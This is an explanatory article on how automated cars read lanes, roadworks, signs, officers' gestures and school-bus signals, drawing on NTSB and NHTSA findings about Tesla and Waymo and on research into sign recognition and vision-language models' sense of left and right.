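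The NTSB found that Autopilot steered left into the gore. With no car ahead to follow, it accelerated towards the 75 mph that Huang had set, and the Tesla hit the barrier's damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph. The car gave no warning and did not brake. Its sensors had detected no hands on the wheel for the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that a game on Huang's phone had probably distracted him.

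The gore looked like a lane from inside, with a painted line on either side and clear asphalt ahead. A system that centres the car between two lines can follow the gore as if it were a lane, even when it locates both lines correctly. A lane graph could have prevented the error by showing that no lane led into the barrier, if the software also knew which lane the car was in. The NTSB also found that Huang would most likely have survived if the highway authority had repaired the cushion after an earlier crash.

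### Tesla's supervised system: 58 incidents, then 80 reports

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) does far more than follow painted lines, but it can still enter the wrong lane. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, of how often the system breaks traffic law and with what consequences. The evaluation covers about 2.88 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents injured a total of 23 people, and nobody died.

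| Alleged behaviour | Company crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running, or failing to detect, a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, crossing a double yellow line, or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints alleged more than one of these, so NHTSA warns against adding the rows together.

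The count had risen to 80 by 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which refers to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. These reports may relate to the alleged defect but are not confirmed violations, and publicity about the investigation could have prompted some of the new complaints. A preliminary evaluation is an early stage of an NHTSA investigation, and neither document contains a finding that FSD is defective.

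Neither document shows what went wrong inside the cars. A Tesla that crosses a double yellow line may have missed the paint, assigned the wrong direction to the oncoming lane, or detected everything correctly and planned an illegal overtaking manoeuvre. NHTSA's questions are designed to distinguish between these possibilities. For each crash, it asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including which signals, wrong-way signs and lane markings the system detected, whether those detections were accurate, and whether they conflicted with map data. It also asked which lane the system planned to enter.

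Drivers may not have time to intervene. Some of the reported lane changes into opposing traffic came with little notice. In the earlier example, where the gap closes in 2.7 seconds, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has 1.2 seconds left to steer or brake. Requiring drivers to supervise the car is a weak safeguard against such fast errors, especially if the screen doesn't indicate what the car is about to do.

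### What changes at roadworks

A car's stored map and the painted lane markings usually agree, but road crews can override both within minutes by putting out cones, barriers and temporary signs. The software then has to update its lane graph by deleting a lane, shifting it sideways or, where both directions take turns using one side of the road, reversing it.

An automated car has to do more than detect the cones, because the gaps between them are easily wide enough to drive through. The US government's manual on traffic control devices recommends that, where a row of cones slants across a lane to close it, the spacing in feet should be no more than the speed limit in miles per hour. Alongside the closed lane, the spacing can be twice that. On a 65 mph freeway, this allows gaps of about 20 metres across the lane and 40 metres alongside it.

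A planner that only avoids occupied space would treat the gap between two cones as open road. Even if the software locates every cone correctly, it still has to infer the line that joins them and work out which side is closed. At 65 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs about 75 metres to stop. If the cones are 20 metres apart, there are only about four of them in that distance.

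Simple rules are not enough to keep automated cars in the correct lane. If cars treated every cone as a lane closure, one that had fallen off a lorry would stop traffic. If they always followed the painted lines, they would drive into roadworks wherever the crew had left the old lines in place. Banning them from lanes mapped as oncoming would prevent many bad errors, but it would leave them stuck when a crew directs traffic onto the other side of the road.

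### How software notices that its map is out of date

Map-change detection compares the stored map with what the sensors measure now. One method draws the stored lanes and crosswalks over the current camera image and uses a neural network to classify whether they match. John Lambert and James Hays tested this in *Trust, but Verify* (2021), with a dataset drawn from thousands of hours of fleet driving in six North American cities. Real changes were too rare to supply enough training examples, so Lambert and Hays altered the maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk that was still on the road. Networks trained on these false maps could also detect real changes.

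The rarity of changes also makes alarms hard to trust. Suppose that one stretch of road in 1,000 has changed, and that a detector flags 90% of changed stretches and 2% of unchanged ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged stretch has really changed is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%

If a second car independently raises the alarm, the probability rises to 67%, and with a third it reaches 99%. A fleet can therefore correct its shared map with confidence after a few cars have passed. In practice the probability rises less, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Correcting the map also doesn't help the first car to arrive, which has to handle the closure with its own sensors.

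When roadworks are planned, the operator can get the schedule and mark the closure on the map in advance. This works only if the schedule is complete and the crew follows it.

### Thirteen closed-zone events in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past signs for a closed ramp in Phoenix and into planned roadworks. Five more such events followed on 19 April. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars detect closures.

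On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it decided to recall the 3,871 fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the cars wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

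Those are different faults. If the system failed to recognise the zone, its description of the road was wrong, as in Phoenix. If it recognised the zone but ranked another hazard as worse, perception may have been correct and planning failed. For instance, a car might have moved between the cones to get away from traffic braking or merging beside it. The filing joins the two faults with "and/or" and gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the seven cars had each one.

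A passenger's account fits either explanation. Elliot Slade was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée in May when their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He told CBS News, in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, that the lanes were merging as they approached. One lane had gone, and he could not tell where another was. He also saw construction signs and lights, so clues to the closure were visible from inside the car, but his account does not show which of them the software had detected.

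Koopman criticises Waymo's response in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He sees no sign that the company acted immediately after the first event, and suggests that its measures after the next five amounted to something like keeping cars out of mapped construction zones. Cars that can't interpret a row of cones would still be at risk wherever a closure is missing from the map or marked in the wrong place.

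In the June update, Waymo changed the software to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them higher priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down helps even when detection is uncertain, because it shortens the stopping distance. By the earlier formula, a car needs 69 metres to stop from 100 km/h but 37 metres from 70 km/h. Waymo also improved its identification of planned works and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and every affected car had the new software by 29 June.

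### November 2026: more closed lanes and a ban

Despite the fix, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, the company changed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones, according to *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report on Boursorama. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents.

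California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all freeways in the state on 11 November. The department cited two events, which CBS News describes in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame; these appear to be the three cars of 9 November. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

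The Interstate 280 event involved a different kind of closure, a traffic break, in which police cars slow down or weave across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The barrier moves, and there may be no cones. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A map could not have shown this closure, and a car that correctly detected all the police vehicles could still have treated them as slow traffic to overtake.

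The DMV stressed the November events came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. It will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, its second such pause of the year according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. It kept serving ordinary streets and said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

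On 19 November Waymo filed two safety recalls, one concerning manual traffic control at junctions and the other (26E086) concerning closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]" and attributes it to the DMV, but his link leads to the 26E086 filing. If the phrase comes from that filing, Waymo was again describing a failure both to recognize a hazard and to respond to it.

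Press counts of the affected vehicles conflict, but the higher count is more credible. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which agrees with Reuters' figure of nearly 4,500. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. That is the number in the June filing, which covered only the fifth generation, so it was probably carried over by mistake.

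Waymo had not finished a remedy for closed lanes when it announced the safety recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger in the meantime. The events show that the June update did not eliminate the fault, but to tell whether it made the fault rarer, we would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly.

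### Would cars do better without stored maps?

Supporters of stored maps can point to PE25012, in which many of the wrong-lane allegations involve permanent features such as double yellow lines, one-way roads and turn-only lanes. A well-checked map contains these even when snow covers the paint. An operator can also change a map for the whole fleet at once. After Waymo's cars drove into flooded roads, the company updated their maps as part of an interim remedy that had reached every affected car by 20 April 2026, according to an NHTSA letter.

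Critics of high-definition maps can point to Waymo's cars entering closed lanes. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) cites the familiar problem of sudden roadworks that the map does not show. The cars then treat the map as evidence for a lane that no longer exists, and every car in the fleet has the same error in its map. These maps also cost money to make and maintain, which limits where a service can operate. Companies such as Tesla and Wayve want cars that can drive on roads that haven't been mapped in such detail.

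The closed-lane incidents are weaker evidence against maps than they look. Waymo's June filing does not list an outdated map among the causes. A car without a map would have encountered the same widely spaced cones and often the same old lane markings. It would still have had to recognise the closure, without a schedule of planned works to warn it.

The Tesla reports also don't clearly show that maps prevent these errors. They are hard to compare with the Waymo incidents because they come largely from complaints about a supervised system in millions of private cars, while the Waymo incidents come from a company's filings about a few thousand driverless ones. Wilkins also mentions an incident of Waymos driving into oncoming traffic, so a detailed map does not rule out that error. Tesla's system also uses some map data. NHTSA asked the company for the version of the map data at each incident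 location, and even an ordinary navigation map can record one-way streets and the number of lanes.

It is better to treat the map as evidence, and to require stronger evidence against it to open a lane than to close one. A few cones should be enough to close a lane that the map shows as open, because a mistake usually causes only a short delay. Opening a lane that the map shows as oncoming should take much more, such as a continuous row of cones, a sign and other traffic already using the lane. When the evidence is mixed, the car can slow down and ask remote staff for help. On a city street it can usually wait for the answer, but at 65 mph it covers 29 metres every second, and if it stops in a live freeway lane it becomes an obstacle.

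## How reliably do cars read signs, signals and officers' gestures?

A lane graph shows where a car can go, but signs, signals and people directing traffic determine whether it may go there now. To obey a sign, the software has to complete four steps:

1. Find the sign in the camera image.
2. Name it, for instance as "no entry".
3. Decide which lane or road it governs.
4. Keep it in memory after it leaves the camera's view.

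In the earlier street example, the no-entry rule for the side street still applies after the parked van hides the sign. Reading traffic lights and police officers' hand signals takes the same four steps.

### What a score of 99.7% leaves out

The best-known scores cover only the second step. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which researchers in Bochum released in 2011, contains more than 50,000 small pictures, each cropped around a single sign. The software chooses one of 43 names for each picture. Human volunteers averaged 98.84%, and a group of neural networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA reached 99.46%. In 2018 Arcos-García and colleagues reported 99.71%, or about 37 mistakes in 12,630 test pictures, which leaves little room for improvement on clear pictures of familiar signs.

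When a picture is already cropped to the sign, the software only has to identify the sign, not find it. In a full street image the sign can be tiny. With the focal length of 2,000 pixels from the earlier example, a sign 60 centimetres wide is only 15 pixels across at 80 metres. Zhu and colleagues (2016) tested both finding and identifying signs on Tsinghua-Tencent 100K, a set of 100,000 Chinese street images. Their network found and correctly identified 91% of the signs, and 88% of the signs it reported were right. Later detectors have done better, but the gap between results on cropped and full images is still a reason for caution.

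Scores are much lower for the third step, linking signs and lights to lanes. TopoPoint scores about 30 out of 100 on the part of OpenLane-V2 that tests these links. Missed lanes and signs also lower this score, so it doesn't measure linking errors alone. It also doesn't apply to cars that load the links from a map.

| Step | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name a cropped sign | German benchmark | 99.7% correct |
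| Find and name signs in a street image | Tsinghua-Tencent 100K | 91% found, 88% of reports correct |
| Link lights and signs to lanes | OpenLane-V2 | About 30 out of 100 |
| Keep a sign in memory | No widely used benchmark | – |

The results use different measures, so they can't be multiplied to give an overall success rate. European rules come closer to measuring the whole process. New cars in the EU must have a system that shows the speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it, and to pass the approval test, the system must show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven. If a car read every sign correctly but applied an exit ramp's limit to the main road, the error would count against it in this test, even though it would score 100% on cropped images of signs.

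The choice of sign classes in a dataset also matters. The German benchmark has no class for signs marking a closed freeway ramp, which Waymo's cars failed to recognise in Phoenix. The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which uses street images from around the world, has more than 300 classes.

### How mirrored training images reverse a sign

Developers often enlarge a training set by adding mirrored copies of its pictures. The copies can usually keep their original labels, since a cat is still a cat when mirrored, but a mirrored "keep right" sign becomes a "keep left" sign. If its label isn't changed, the network learns to label "keep left" signs as "keep right".

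The German benchmark shows how much damage this can do. Its training set has 2,070 pictures of "keep right" and 300 of "keep left". Suppose the training software mirrors half of all pictures at random and leaves the labels alone. The network then sees about 1,185 pictures that look like "keep left":

- 1,035 are mirrored "keep right" signs, labelled "keep right".
- 150 are genuine "keep left" signs, labelled "keep left".

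Because 87% of these pictures are labelled "keep right", the network will learn to give that label to "keep left" signs as well as to real "keep right" signs. If the two classes were equal in size, the network could do no better than chance at telling them apart.

The problem would barely lower the overall score. The test set has only 90 pictures of "keep left", so getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. A network that had scored 99.46% would still score about 98.75%, close to the human average. To find the problem, developers would have to check the score for each class or count how often the network swaps left and right.

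This mistake is easy to make. Training software from Ultralytics, which publishes a popular family of object detectors, mirrors half of the images by default. It moves each box to match the mirrored image but leaves the class name unchanged. That is fine for cars and pedestrians, but a developer who trains the detector on arrows has to switch mirroring off or swap the left and right labels.

If developers swap the labels correctly when they mirror the pictures, the 2,070 "keep right" pictures become 2,070 extra examples of "keep left". Signs with numbers or words don't have a valid mirror image, so developers should not mirror them. In a full street scene, mirroring also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the lane directions and headings in the labels have to change too. Mirrored pictures are useful for testing as well as training.

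### A green arrow for the next lane

Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 50 km/h in a straight-ahead lane, with a left-turn lane to its left. On the far side, a green left arrow hangs above the turn lane and a round red light hangs above the car's lane. The software detects both signals and identifies them correctly.

A simple method assigns each signal to the lane that it appears to hang above. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the arrow is 3.5 metres to the left of the centre of the car's lane, and the boundary between the lanes is halfway, at 1.75 metres. When the signals are 60 metres away, the angle that separates a right assignment from a wrong one is

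arctan(1.75 / 60) ≈ 1.7°

If a camera points 2 degrees off its calibrated direction, the arrow 60 metres ahead appears 2.1 metres to the side of its true position, enough to place it over the car's own lane. A slight bend can have the same effect if the software assumes that the lane is straight. Over a distance d, a curve of radius R shifts the lane sideways by about d² / (2R). A bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, which a driver would hardly notice, shifts the lane by 1.8 metres over 60 metres.

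The car would then treat the green arrow as its own signal and drive through a red light. Oncoming cars might be turning left across its path on their own green arrow.

The error shrinks as the car gets closer. At 21 metres, where a car at 50 km/h must start braking hard to stop short of the signals, the car would confuse the lanes only if its angular error were almost 5 degrees. Errors that remain at that distance are more likely to come from the junction's layout, for example where the signals stand on a corner post and don't line up with the lanes.

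The software can also check the arrow against the lane graph. A left arrow can't govern a lane that only leads straight on. The check is weaker for round lights. If a car in the left-turn lane has a red arrow but mistakes the round green light next to it for its own signal, the check won't catch the error, because in the United States a round green light usually allows a left turn once oncoming traffic has passed.

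A stored map can record which signal governs which lane. Waymo's Open Motion Dataset, released for research in 2021, lists signal states lane by lane, with separate codes for arrows and round lights. The car still has to match each signal in its camera image to the right one on the map, and portable signals at roadworks won't be on the map.

Assignment errors may explain some of the red-light reports about Tesla's supervised system. In the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA mentions several incidents at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Repeated failures at one place suggest a local cause. The signal layout, an obstructed view or an error in Tesla's map could equally be responsible, and NHTSA doesn't say which it was.

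### Altered signs, and why memory helps

Eykholt and colleagues showed in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) that small alterations to a stop sign could make a network classify it as a speed limit sign. The network was wrong in every picture taken from set positions and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had trained the network themselves and gave it cropped images of signs, and they did not test whether a car would have driven through the junction.

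In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee got a similar result with a commercial product, the camera system in 2016 Teslas. It read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to speed the car up. A newer version of the camera did not make the mistake.

The most informative test of cars on sale is Wang and colleagues' *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025), which tried published attacks on the sign recognition in several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against specific functions of specific systems, but most did not carry over to other systems, and overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested.

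Wang and colleagues think a major reason is what they call spatial memorization. Many commercial systems store a sign once they detect it and keep it until the car has passed the sign's location. An alteration can hide a sign from such a system only if it works for the whole approach, because a single correct reading is enough to store the sign.

Suppose that a sign is in view for 80 metres. At 50 km/h the car takes 5.8 seconds to cover that distance, or 58 frames at ten frames a second. If an alteration hides the sign in 95% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding it throughout is

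0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5%

The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous. If the software wrongly detects a sign in 5% of frames, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 58 frames, and it then stores the false sign. Requiring several readings in a row reduces this risk but makes a real sign easier to miss. As with tracking, errors in successive frames are rarely independent, so neither percentage is a forecast for a real car, but they show why a misreading rate per frame is a poor measure of what the car will do.

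These tests used driver-assistance systems, not driverless taxis, which can also look up permanent signs on a map. For most cars, deliberate attacks are probably a less common problem than graffiti, fading, snow and overgrown branches, which memory also helps with.

### School buses: stopping, then driving on

A US school bus has a stop sign on a hinged arm on the driver's side. When the arm is out and the red lights flash, other drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver folds the arm away. On an undivided road, this applies in both directions. A map can't store the sign's location because the sign moves with the bus.

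NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October 2025, after a media report about a Waymo with no human supervisor on board. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that the car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and past the extended stop arm while students were getting off. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle of its car's approach. That would be a failure to see the signals, not to interpret them. But US school buses also have red lights at the front, so the explanation fits the car's approach better than its later movement around the front of the bus.

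Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that there had been similar incidents before. The Austin school district soon documented 19 such incidents. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a Waymo passed a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during its morning and afternoon school runs, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had.

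NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, describes a different fault, in which Waymo's cars were stopped or stopping for a school bus but then moved off too early. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding to a bus, the software sometimes identified the car as a possible obstruction to that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

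The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo rolled the release out widely in mid-September. In the first case that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out.

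In these cases perception seems to have worked, because the car was already yielding to the bus, so more training pictures of stop arms would not have helped. The prediction software wrongly found that the car was in the way, and the planning software ranked getting out of the way above staying put. Waymo changed that ranking in an update that reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

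The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions, and states that the sensors for detecting pedestrians were fully functional as the cars passed. This is only partly reassuring, because the sensors can't detect someone hidden behind a bus. By the earlier formula, a car at 40 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, so it would hit a child who stepped out from behind the bus 10 metres ahead. At 5 mph (8 km/h), it could stop within 2 metres.

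Waymo's chief safety officer claimed that the November updates made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), but his statement included no rates for the cars or for human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district counted at least five violations after Waymo told it of a fix. The update took 12 days to reach every car, so some of these violations may have involved cars with the old software.

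### A wrong "No" in Austin

That excuse doesn't apply to an incident on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update was complete. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street is undivided, with two lanes each way and a left-turn lane. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

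The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

The software correctly stopped the car but wasn't certain about the signals. A remote agent then gave it a wrong answer, and that single reply was enough to cancel the stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the agent gave that answer. The agent may have seen a poor image or misread a clear one. A stricter design could require a second opinion, or keep the car stopped for as long as its own cameras still gave some evidence of a stop arm.

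Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it. That supports Waymo's argument that human drivers set a low standard here. But the driver who followed the Waymo may have taken its passing the bus as a sign that it was safe to go.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the 2025 remedy had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date. The agency also wants to identify what caused them, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

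That majority shows that the update did not end the violations, but not that it had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and the period since then is almost 51 weeks. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 85% of them would fall in the later period, even without growth in the fleet. A bare majority would therefore suggest an improvement, though school holidays and changes in reporting complicate the comparison.

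Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A count of citations can miss some incidents, because somebody has to record each violation and the authorities have to pursue it. Several weeks of that period also fell in the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would be how many stopped school buses the cars met and what share of them they passed illegally.

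### Losing sight of an officer

A police officer directing traffic can overrule every sign and signal at a junction. The car's software has to find the officer, interpret a movement that lasts a second or two, and work out which drivers it is for. An officer may stop one street with one hand while waving a second street through with the other, so the software can recognise a gesture correctly and still assign it to the wrong road. Wiederer and colleagues (2020) published 250 recorded sequences of traffic gestures for training such software. Actors performed the gestures, so the recordings are useful for learning the movements but are a weak test of how the software would handle a busy junction.

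On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which draws on Waymo's filing for safety recall 26E087. AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site with a mocking tone, but Reuters also reported, in The Straits Times, that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

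A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same event, although the public version omits the day. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a Waymo in Austin was heading west towards a junction where police were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. A car from its right entered at the same time because an officer had directed it to. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the cars collided. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. Tow trucks removed both vehicles, and Waymo reported no injuries.

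The initial stop suggests that the software had interpreted the gesture correctly. It then wrongly dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view. The obstruction also hid the other car, so seeing no car at the junction was weak evidence that the way was clear.

Bayes' rule shows how the software should treat a blocked view. Suppose it is 95% certain that the officer still wants the car to wait. If a lorry blocks the view, the car will not see the officer whether or not the order still stands, so the probability should stay at 95%. If the view is clear and the system would miss an officer who was still there 10% of the time, one frame without the officer lowers the probability to

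(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 66%

The software therefore has to record why it can't see the officer. A speed limit normally holds until another sign replaces it, and an officer's order to stop should likewise hold until the officer gives a new signal or has clearly left.

Waymo began sending an update to its cars in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The safety recall covers the same vehicles as the one for closed freeway lanes. According to AutoSpies, Waymo filed the recall only in November partly because the company and NHTSA had been discussing how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control.

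A car can also cause trouble by obeying an officer's order for too long. If the officer walks away while a lorry blocks the view, a car still waiting for permission to move could block the junction indefinitely. Similarly, during a large power cut in San Francisco in 2025, driverless cars stopped at unlit traffic lights and in the middle of junctions, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Waiting is usually safer than driving into cross traffic, but a car also needs a way to tell when an instruction has ended.

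## Can vision-language models tell left from right well enough to drive?

A detector can recognise only the kinds of object its developers labelled. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, was trained on much of the web, so it may recognise a hand-written "road closed" board or an overturned horse trailer without special training. Developers put these models into driving systems mainly for that general knowledge. But to use it, the car also has to determine which lane the board closes and on which side to pass the trailer. The better models now correctly answer most simple questions about left and right in a picture, but they do much worse at working out which way an object in the picture is facing.

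### What the models do in a car

*Vega* (2026) describes how the role of vision-language models in driving has grown. Early systems only described the scene and reasoned about it. Later ones wrote the car's path as a text list of coordinates, but language models handle precise numbers poorly. Developers then added a planning module that outputs the path directly, creating what is called a vision-language-action model.

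In other designs, such as *WorldVLM* (2026), the language model makes high-level decisions, like whether to slow down or overtake, and a second network works out the exact path.

*MindVLA-U1* (2026) reports that driving models with a language component have often planned worse than similar models without one. Many models with language receive only a few fixed commands while driving, so their language ability contributes little.

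The harm from confusing left and right depends on how the system uses language. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* distinguishes between language for training, for planning on the road, and for explaining a decision afterwards. A wrong "left" in an explanation misleads the reader, but in a planning instruction it can send the car to the wrong side of an obstacle.

### From pixels to the word "left"

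A vision-language model first cuts the image into small square patches. InternVL3, a family of open models, can resize a picture to a tile of 448 × 448 pixels and divide it into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. An image encoder processes the patches and merges them in groups of four, then passes the resulting 256 units to a language model, which processes them much like words.

A patch showing a red brake light looks the same wherever it is in the image, so the encoder gives each patch a position code for its row and column. InternVL3 has a learned code for each cell of the grid. Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead rotates each patch's internal vectors by angles proportional to its row and column. When the encoder compares two patches, the difference between their angles indicates how far apart they are.

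Shrinking the picture also removes detail. In the earlier camera example, a car 100 metres away is about 36 pixels wide and 30 high. If the model squeezes the full 1,920 × 1,080 pixel image into a single tile, the car shrinks to about 8 × 12 pixels, smaller than one patch. By default, InternVL3 avoids some of this loss by splitting a large image into as many as 12 tiles.

When a model wrongly answers "left" to the question "Is the cyclist to the left or right of the van?", the fault may lie in any of three steps:

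- **Seeing:** the encoder misses the cyclist or loses her position.
- **Linking:** the encoder has both positions, but the language model mixes up the objects and reports where the van is relative to the cyclist.
- **Wording:** the model tends to say "left" whatever the picture shows, or it means somebody else's left.

The answer alone does not show which step failed. Better cameras might help with the first, but not with the other two.

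### What happens when only the position codes change

To find out where the answers come from, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, changed the position codes and left every pixel alone. In a grid with W columns, they replaced each patch's column number w with

W − 1 − w

In a grid of 32 columns numbered from 0, a patch in column 3 gets the code for column 28. If the model uses these codes to tell left from right, it should answer as though the photograph were mirrored. The researchers also mirrored the real photographs and compared the two answers to each question.

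The main test used 383 left–right questions from CV-Bench, a public benchmark. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the model's answer to the original photograph matched its answer to the mirrored one.

| Model | Correct on original photographs | Match before the edit | Match after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
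| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 8.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 6.3% | 89.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 19.8% | 84.3% |

The edit mostly affected answers about left and right. It changed only 3% to 8% of answers to up–down questions that the models had answered correctly for both the original photograph and a flipped version. When the researchers removed the column codes from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B, accuracy on left–right questions fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

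The language model also numbers the units it receives, but mirroring those numbers changed at most 2.8% of the left–right answers that had been correct for both the original and the mirrored photograph. This is weak evidence about Qwen2.5-VL, because the edit barely alters that model's calculations. The edit alters InternVL3's calculations much more, but still changed few of its answers.

The match rates of 84% to 93% overstate how closely the answers follow the codes. With only two options, any disruption that changes an answer produces the "mirrored" one. Cui and colleagues therefore also shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than shuffles that kept it. But the shuffles that kept the order still flipped 17% to 44% of answers, so part of the effect comes from disruption alone.

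A second benchmark, What'sUp, offers four options: left, right, on and under. Mirroring the codes changed 72% to 95% of the left–right answers to the opposite side. In the Qwen models, random shuffles usually moved less than a third of the changed answers to the opposite side, about what guessing would give. Shifting all the codes by half the grid worked almost as well as mirroring them, but that also swaps the left and right halves of the picture.

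The encoder's position codes therefore strongly influence the answer. To see why the models still make mistakes, the researchers swapped the two objects in each question. This should reverse the answer, because if the cyclist is to the left of the van, the van is to the right of the cyclist. In 64% to 93% of the left–right and up–down errors, depending on the model, the answer stayed the same after the swap.

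Some of these errors come from a bias toward one answer. The smallest Qwen model in the study, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered "left" to 71% of the left–right questions, although "left" was correct for only 48%. Of its wrong left–right answers, 93% matched its answer to a blank grey picture. Other errors may come from linking the relation to the wrong object or from ignoring the second object. If both objects are in the left half of the picture, a model that uses only the position of the first object will answer "left" both before and after the swap. The swap test can't separate these causes.

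The study covers models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its questions about left and right use only the camera's viewpoint, not another road user's, and it does not test motion.

### Which way is it facing?

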